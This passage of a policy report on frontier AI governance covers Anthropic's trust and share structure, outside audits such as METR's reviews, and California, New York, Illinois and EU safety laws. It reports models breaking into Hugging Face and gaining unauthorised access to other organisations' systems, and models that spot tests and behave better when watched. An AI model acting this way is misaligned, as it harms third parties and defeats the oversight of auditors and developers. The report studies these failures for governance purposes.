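The third route is a safeguard for investors, in case the trustees behave badly or the experiment fails. Anthropic's 2023 announcement and the lawyers' account both say that the percentage of votes required rises as the trust gains power, but neither gives the figure. It matters because a few large investors might together reach 70% of the votes, while 95% would be almost impossible to reach without the founders. The trust agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026, and loops found no such override in the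 company's certificate of incorporation.

The lawyers also explain that if the trustees neglect their duty, only the company and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough can sue. Nobody can sue on behalf of the public, although the trust exists largely for its benefit. If the trustees became too friendly with management, enforcing the trust would be left to the company that management runs and to its investors.

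### What the share filing shows

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Under its *Form S-1* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders will receive a single Class F share just before the sale, with 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. The share has no claim on profits, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. With these votes, the founders will elect every director whom the trust does not.

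The filing warns that public investors generally cannot affect the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If most of the founders cannot agree, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the public's votes. The founders lose that share once the number of them still at the company has been below three for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust's relative power would grow as the founders left.

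Anthropic's reason for the arrangement is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to an early copy of the filing quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The arrangement could well help with safety. For example, shareholders who lost money because of Anthropic's pause on general releases could not vote the founders out for it. But shareholders also could not vote them out for ending the pause too early. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which weakens the temptation to chase profits, but they would also lose less if the company did badly, while keeping their votes.

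The filing also denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees will receive special Class E shares, which let them vote on a few matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the people the trust is meant to check could remove that check if enough employees agreed. Requiring employees' agreement is safer than letting the founders act alone, and some employees might be the trust's strongest defenders, but OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive against the board in 2023.

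Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may be good at choosing directors and hard for a chief executive to intimidate, but they would probably need technical help to tell whether a model was ready for release.

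### The two structures compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, after the share sale |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors | The Foundation appoints the whole PBC board | The trust elects a majority, and the founders' votes decide the rest |
| Who removes them | The Foundation, or two thirds of shareholders, up to a third of the board a year | The trust, for the directors it elects |
| Information | The safety committee's chair sees what the PBC's board sees | Trustees can ask for information, which the company may sometimes withhold |
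| Staff | The PBC must supply what the Foundation reasonably needs; no known oversight staff by September 2026 | Trustees can ask the company for resources |
| Amendment | The Foundation must approve changes to its main rights and notify the attorneys general | Trustees and shareholders together, or a large majority of votes without the trustees |
| Outside enforcement | Two state attorneys general | None on the public's behalf |

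OpenAI's structure is stronger on paper. A committee has explicit power to halt releases, the directors have a strict duty on safety, and public officials can go to court over both. Its main weakness is that the Foundation mostly oversees itself, because almost the same people sit on its board and the company's.

Anthropic separates its overseers from its managers much better than OpenAI does, since its trustees do not run the company or profit from its shares. But the trustees have less direct power, and no public official can make them use it. Their work is also harder to judge from outside. If OpenAI's committee asks for a delay, someone can later testify to it, but if a trustee picks a cautious director and management never proposes risky plans as a result, there will be no record of those plans.

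Both companies could fix some of this without new legislation. OpenAI could put more people like Kolter on the Foundation's board, hire engineers for the safety committee and require staff to report any containment failure to the committee within a day. Anthropic could publish the trust agreement and give the trustees a direct power to delay a release. It could also sign an agreement like OpenAI's with a state attorney general, but it would be doing so voluntarily, whereas OpenAI accepted that supervision only because it had started as a charity.

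## What outside reviewers can and cannot verify

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release and Anthropic's trustees can replace directors, but neither group can act on a danger it doesn't know about. Outside reviewers could alert both groups, as well as regulators and the public. How much reviewers can verify depends on the claim and what the company lets them see.

### Five claims and the access they need

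Outside reviewers' access ranges from public documents, at the lowest level, through ordinary use of the product, versions of the model without safeguards, internal logs and interviews with staff, to a continuous presence inside the company. A developer with a safety policy makes at least five kinds of claim, and reviewers need much more access than public documents provide to verify most of them.

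| Claim | What an outsider can learn without special access | What a proper check needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Whether the released product shows it with the safeguards on | A version without safeguards, and time to draw out its best performance |
| The safeguards work | Whether simple attempts get past them | Freedom to attack them, and records of where they run |
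| Staff use the model safely inside the company | Almost nothing | Internal logs, monitoring records and interviews |
| The company followed its safety policy | Whether it published what it promised | Dated test results, decision records and interviews with anyone who objected |
| The company disclosed its incidents | Whether incidents already known appear in its reports | Raw transcripts, internal incident reports and a protected channel for staff |

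If a released model refuses a tester's request for help with a weapon, the tester learns that the safeguards worked once, but not whether the model could have helped. To find that out, the tester needs a version that does not refuse and enough skill to get good work from it, since a poorly run test can make a capable model look weak.

Safeguards can also work where outsiders test them and be missing elsewhere. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were not running on about 133 million conversations with the company's contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Someone testing the public product would have had no reason to suspect this gap, which Anthropic disclosed itself.

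Until recently, outside evaluators often received only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business is testing models, and it wants the embedded role it recommends, but it is right about the timing. Harm inside a company may also depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model.

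Checking whether a company followed its policy mostly means reading its records and talking to its staff. In February 2026, Google said it had run extra evaluations on an updated Gemini model. An auditor could have asked for the dated results and spoken to whoever ran them, but the Midas Project, which raised the matter, could only ask Google again.

Documents alone may not help much. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an auditor with a million documents is as stuck as an auditor with none. Auditors "need access to people, primarily", he told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

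The continuous presence of outside reviewers inside a developer is new. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer host outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six people from METR received company hardware, a place to work and almost the same access as its own risk team. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*), but it can redact confidential material.

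Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

### Four levels of assurance

A company can call its model "independently audited" whether the auditor spent three weeks with the model or two years with the company's logs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) to make the difference clear. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, leads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits.

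| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one model, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Differences between documents and practice; any concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff across several departments | Negligence; results picked because they look good | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
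| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

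The levels describe how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude at level 3 that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

The biggest jump is between levels 2 and 3. An auditor at the lower levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but assumes that the company is basically honest. Suppose a developer has secretly trained a model. A level 2 auditor can repeat the company's tests on every model it knows about and find nothing wrong. A level 3 auditor also adds up the computing power. If the declared training runs and other uses account for only 80% of the computing the company's chips did that year, the auditor can ask about the remaining 20%.

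Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, but even several million dollars a year is little to a frontier developer. Expertise and the companies' willingness to open their records are probably scarcer than money.

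Because models and their safeguards change often, they also want audit findings to expire. The auditor would state the conditions a conclusion depends on, and the certificate would lapse when those conditions changed. For a company's governance, an annual or half-yearly review might be enough.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

METR's 2026 reviews are the best public examples of what outsiders can learn at different levels of access. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as of mid-July. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) as low, up from very low in February.

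In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supports the rating by arguing that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic then gave METR the internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one.

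Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal report, without the embedded access that Anthropic announced that month. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Its comments led to only minor changes in wording and method and did not change the conclusions.

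The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

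Although Anthropic and METR used the same word for the risk in July, this disagreement matters more for the next model than for the ones under review. If a model is safe because its abilities are limited, that reassurance ends when the company trains a more capable one. The company then needs to know how well its other protections work.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could report this, but outsiders cannot look at the examples and decide whether they agree.

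METR had reached a similar verdict in May on another part of the February report, where Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and how they were framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR based its agreement largely on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

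### More access, less public evidence

In November METR published two more pieces of work, based on much deeper access: Anthropic had shared the private version of its August report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but called it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

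The threshold concerns how much AI speeds up the company's progress. Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it wrote that its central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A reader of the public report would reasonably have assumed that the speed-up was well below the threshold.

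METR could make this useful correction because it had both versions, but most of the evidence behind the wider assessment remains secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what the reviewers had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The reviewers had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether their findings depended on it. They published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

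METR said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team might have read it differently. Deeper access let the reviewers judge more for themselves, but the public had to take more on trust, and that trust depends on whether the reviewers are independent.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A developer that picks its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and auditors know this even if their fees do not depend on their findings. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may also worry about losing access, which matters even to a non-profit that takes no fee.

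Other professions limit the share of an auditor's annual fees that may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. This is hard to apply to AI, because a firm that worked equally for the six companies that signed the White House accord, and for nobody else, would get about 17% of its income from each. It could get below the limit by taking other kinds of work, but it would need enough other business to keep a specialised team going.

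Some of the pressure on auditors is social. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, partly because of these connections and partly because METR is small and Anthropic can revoke its access. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

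Embedding may strengthen these ties. Chiodo worries that auditors who have a desk and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

METR's published work counts against the harsher version of this charge, since a captured reviewer would be unlikely to call its host's evidence inadequate in May and, in effect, again in October. But in all these reviews METR agreed that the overall risk was low. We do not yet know how Anthropic would treat a reviewer who publicly concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use, or whether a reviewer who wanted to keep reviewing Anthropic's models would publish that conclusion.

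### The experiment in Gujarat

Factories provide unusually good evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

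For the chosen plants, they changed the auditor's position in several ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so the money did not come from the plant.
- They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the readings, which are known as back-checks. Auditors did not know which readings these would be.
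- In the second year, they also paid auditors partly according to how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, the audits were close to worthless. Auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot), while back-checks put the share at 59%.

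With the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the pollution limit. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations, a fairly modest fall that came mostly from the worst polluters. Because Duflo and colleagues assigned plants at random, we can be fairly confident that the new rules caused both changes. We can be less sure which rule mattered most, because the auditors faced several at once.

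The regulator's powers probably explain why honest reports led to cleaner plants. It could order a plant to close or have its electricity cut off, and it tended to save these penalties for extreme violations, so the heaviest polluters had the most to fear from an accurate reading. The experiment only improved the information available to a regulator that already had these powers.

### What carries over to AI

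Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and there are not many more qualified auditors. Gujarat's central pool would be the easiest part of its audit system to copy, because a fund can work with only a few companies paying in. No auditor's fee would then depend on pleasing a particular developer. But if the developers jointly ran the fund, auditors would still have reason to please the industry.

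Random assignment would work less smoothly. With four qualified auditors and a draw every year, each auditor would audit the same company about once every four years, so they would get to know each other. A company still could not punish a strict auditor by hiring another, which was the main point of the rule in Gujarat. Specialisation is a bigger problem. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, studies the inner workings of models, and its skills would be wasted if a draw sent it to inspect a company's defences against biological misuse. If each speciality had its own draw, there might be only one auditor to choose from.

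Random assignment would also, over time, show each auditor the secrets of several competitors. Companies might respond by showing every auditor less.

A back-check requires something that can be measured again. A second technician can take a reading in the same chimney and compare it with a legal limit. A second AI auditor could repeat an evaluation if the company kept a copy of the exact model, and could recount the answers to a survey. But no instrument can measure whether the risk of a catastrophe is low. Another team with the same access could write its own assessment without seeing the first, though this would require twice as many experts, who are scarce.

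Brundage and colleagues suggest a permanent body to check auditors' work, like the one that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. It could repeat a sample of audits and withdraw the credentials of firms that did them badly. They also wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them directly dependent on the companies. The accord's signatories are due to have hired their auditors by then, and the accord lets each company choose its own. Laws that require audits or license auditors could change this.

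### What the science cannot yet settle

Even an independent auditor would have no agreed standard to audit against. An accountant can compare a company's books with detailed accounting rules, but Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria for frontier AI that are detailed enough to use in the same way. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes reliable tests as still "notoriously difficult" to construct.

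A badly chosen standard can make an audit pointless. In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) notes that the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Employers could comply without answering the question that job applicants cared about.

#### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may be able to detect, from an artificial task or an unlikely story, that it is being tested, and may then behave better than it would otherwise. METR's main disagreement with a report on sabotage that Anthropic wrote in early 2026 was about this problem: METR (2026) thought the company's alignment tests might be weaker than they looked because the model recognised them. Anthropic's August report lists the same possibility among its limitations.

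A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is misaligned. A well-behaved model always passes the test, and a misaligned one passes 20% of the time if it does not realise that it is a test. If the model passes, the auditor's suspicion should fall to

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 2%.

Now suppose that a misaligned model recognises the test nine times out of ten and always behaves well when it does. Its chance of passing rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 92%. After a pass, the auditor's suspicion should be

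0.1 × 0.92 / (0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 9%.

The auditor has run the same test, got the same result and learned almost nothing.

In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, reported that models also adapt their answers to who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this no longer happens with newer models, which makes the problem harder to spot.

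Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt replies that reviewing random conversations "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Both could be right. Auditors could use a sample of ordinary use to check whether test results are realistic, but not to learn how a model would behave in a situation that has not come up yet.

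#### Secrets

Confidentiality limits audits. Companies hesitate to show auditors their model weights or research plans because each new person with access increases the risk of a leak. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but regards both incidents as near misses. An evaluator with deep access to several frontier developers would be a tempting target for attackers.

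The company also decides how much of the result to keep from the public. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". For example, a detail about how fast a company's research is going may both help its competitors and embarrass its chief executive.

Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator. The public would get a summary, along with the auditor's statement that it is fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. Someone other than the managers and their chosen reviewer would then see the evidence, but outsiders still could not check it.

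### What an audit changes without the power to stop a release

METR cannot stop Anthropic from releasing anything, but preparing for METR's review has already led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

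METR had not found the fourth incident and had no power to demand the wider search. Anthropic's staff simply had to go back through their records for someone else, and explaining work to another person sometimes reveals mistakes in it. A company that expects an outside review also has a reason to check its own work more carefully beforehand.

Companies have also corrected themselves in response to reviewers. OpenAI extended the coverage of its internal monitoring after outside testers found gaps, and Anthropic revised drafts of its risk reports during METR's reviews. The companies were willing to make these changes, which were a small burden compared with cancelling a model.

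Outside review can also generate publicity. METR's November assessment led news outlets to report that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slowdown (for example, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026)). Anthropic paused its general releases less than four weeks later. It is unclear whether the assessment influenced that decision, but it let journalists compare what Amodei was asking of the industry with a measurement that his company did not solely control.

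An auditor's report also affects people who do have power. A director who receives a written warning about a model can no longer claim ignorance, and a trustee without technical training has something specific to ask about. The auditors in Gujarat could not close a plant either, but their readings mattered because they went to a regulator that could.

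## What safety laws add to a company's own rules

Since 1 January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a large AI developer for breaking its own safety policy. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect over the next two years. No American regulator can have an AI developer's electricity cut off, as Gujarat's regulator could with a polluting plant. The European Union goes further than the American states by imposing duties that apply whatever a company has promised.

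### How SB 53 makes a policy enforceable

The text of SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. For them the law works like this:

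1. The developer writes a safety framework and publishes it. The framework must explain the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses internally. The company decides what the approach is.
2. The developer must follow what it has written.
3. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
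4. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the part that outside evaluators played in them.
5. It must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
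6. If the developer breaks these duties, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is.

Suppose a company's framework promises that outsiders will test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons before release, and the company skips a test. It has now broken California law, even if the model turns out to be harmless. In 2025 it would have faced no penalty under this law. Covering up the missing test would be a separate violation, because California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

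The framework is therefore a binding rule in the sense used here, since the company cannot waive the penalty. But the company can still change the framework, and it has 30 days to publish a change. A developer could arguably drop the test, release the model the next day, and publish and explain the change a month later. A court might hold that the published version applies until the company replaces it, but the company would still decide what the new version requires.

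The penalties in SB 53 also apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must publish basic information about each model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but these duties are not binding because the law sets no penalty for breaking them. A start-up with billions of dollars of investment and almost no revenue could train a very capable model and face no fine under SB 53 for hiding an accident.

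#### Would the Hugging Face breach count?

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower than it sounds. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

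When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, nobody was reported hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach only if the models had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Both points are arguable, so OpenAI may not have had to report one of the best-known AI safety failures of 2026.

The public might not know either way. California exempts these reports from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them, starting in January 2027.

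### What New York adds

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of SB 53, including its thresholds. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

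New York has stricter rules than California on reporting incidents. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so it cannot gain time by putting off a conclusion.

The more important addition is a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, this office can write regulations to carry out the Act and consider additional reporting requirements, such as what companies must disclose after an incident. If the definition of an incident proves too narrow, the office could ask for more information without waiting for a new statute. Large developers will pay for the office in proportionate shares, so it will not depend entirely on the state budget.

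A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with the office before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement mainly covers the company's ownership, addresses and contacts. Filing it is a little like getting a licence, except that the Act gives the office no grounds for rejecting a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

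### What Illinois adds

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, 2026). Developers must have a framework and undergo audits from 1 January 2028. As in New York, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

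The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is quite specific about the audit:

- The developer and the auditor may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.
- The auditor gets everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may make auditors read material on its premises and restrict their notes.
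- The report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material departures and assess its internal controls.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

This is a considerable improvement on the White House accord, which leaves access and independence to the companies. Skipping the audit would also be a violation in itself. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement the researchers in Gujarat changed, and the attorney general receives only the redacted report.

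The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, which mostly requires it to follow its own framework. If the framework accepts a filter that stops 60% of dangerous requests, and the filter does that, the auditor could give the company a clean report. A bad report would not by itself stop a release, though it would help the attorney general bring a lawsuit.

### Who can be an auditor

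Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. California is trying to create some. SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It must also decide when to suspend a designation, for instance after a cybersecurity lapse.

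Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations, and the office of the California state senator who wrote the bill calls the framework voluntary. Developers still have some reason to hire one, because if someone sues them over harm caused by their model, an audit done to the state's standard counts as relevant evidence, although it does not settle the case.

A companion law, AB 1405, requires California to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of compliance with state law. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and anyone can report an auditor's misconduct. A state agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the register.

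California therefore regulates auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them, while Illinois requires audits but sets few rules on who can perform them. A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, but the legislature dropped the requirement. The delay until 2030 was meant to give the auditing profession time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

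The states' rules could still work together if developers choose California-designated auditors for their Illinois audits. But the timing is awkward because California's criteria are due the day Illinois's audit duty begins, and the register may open as much as a year later. More states may join. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme for auditors, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that helped with the Illinois and California bills.

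### Europe's duty to reduce the risk itself

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". Its provider must test it, assess and reduce that risk, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

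The European statute differs from SB 53 mainly in what counts as a breach. In California, a company can comply by following its own framework, even if that framework is undemanding. The European statute itself requires the company to reduce the risk, so the Commission could find that a developer had broken the law even if it had fully followed its own policy.

The Code of Practice makes the vague phrase "reduce the risk" more precise. Signing it is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act's compulsory duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy, report on each model before putting it on the market and, with some exceptions, use independent evaluators. Most of the leading American developers signed the Code in 2025, but Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. The Act's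 duties still apply to Meta, so it must show compliance another way.

The Commission also has stronger powers than officials in any of the three states. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to add safeguards, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers apply only to models placed on that market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. The American state laws do require large developers to assess the risks of internal use and send officials summaries.

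| | When it applies | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Can officials withdraw a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | No express power |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No express power |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No express power |
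| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Without undue delay; the Code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |

### What the fines are worth

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, or about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, it would bring in enough revenue to cover California's maximum penalty for one violation in roughly eight minutes, and a $3 million penalty for a repeated violation in New York or Illinois in 23 minutes. A company that refused to file New York's disclosure statement for a whole year would owe $365,000 in daily penalties, or about three minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

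A company could pay more for several violations. The statutes include no rule for counting them, and a court might count each untested model or misleading statement as a separate violation. Still, in the earlier invented example, where skipping three months of tests was worth $400 million, California would need to prove 400 violations to take away the gain.

The maximum European fine is much larger, at 3% of annual revenue. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, so the maximum would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. A fine of that size could change a decision about testing.

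But the Act bases fines on the previous financial year's turnover, so the faster a company grows, the smaller a fine is relative to its current revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. A full year at that rate would come to $5.6 billion, and a 3% fine would be $168 million. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was bringing in that much revenue in less than a day.

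An order to withdraw a model does not have this weakness. If Europe accounted for a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, a figure used here only for illustration, losing that market would cost the company about $37 million a day, or $1.1 billion a month, until it complied. However, the Commission may be reluctant to take a popular product away from European businesses, which would weaken the threat.

In the American states, publicity may matter more than the fine. When a watchdog accuses a company, the company can dispute the facts and wait for public attention to fade. If an attorney general sues, the company has to answer in court, and its customers and investors will read the complaint. In the condition for keeping a promise, the fine adds almost nothing to F, but a lawsuit could add a good deal to R if someone actually brings one.

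### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test in February 2026, five weeks after it took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that the group said OpenAI's framework required.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, because it read the requirement as covering only models that could also act on their own for long periods. No outsider could overrule this reading under the framework alone, but a court could under SB 53 if the attorney general brought a case.

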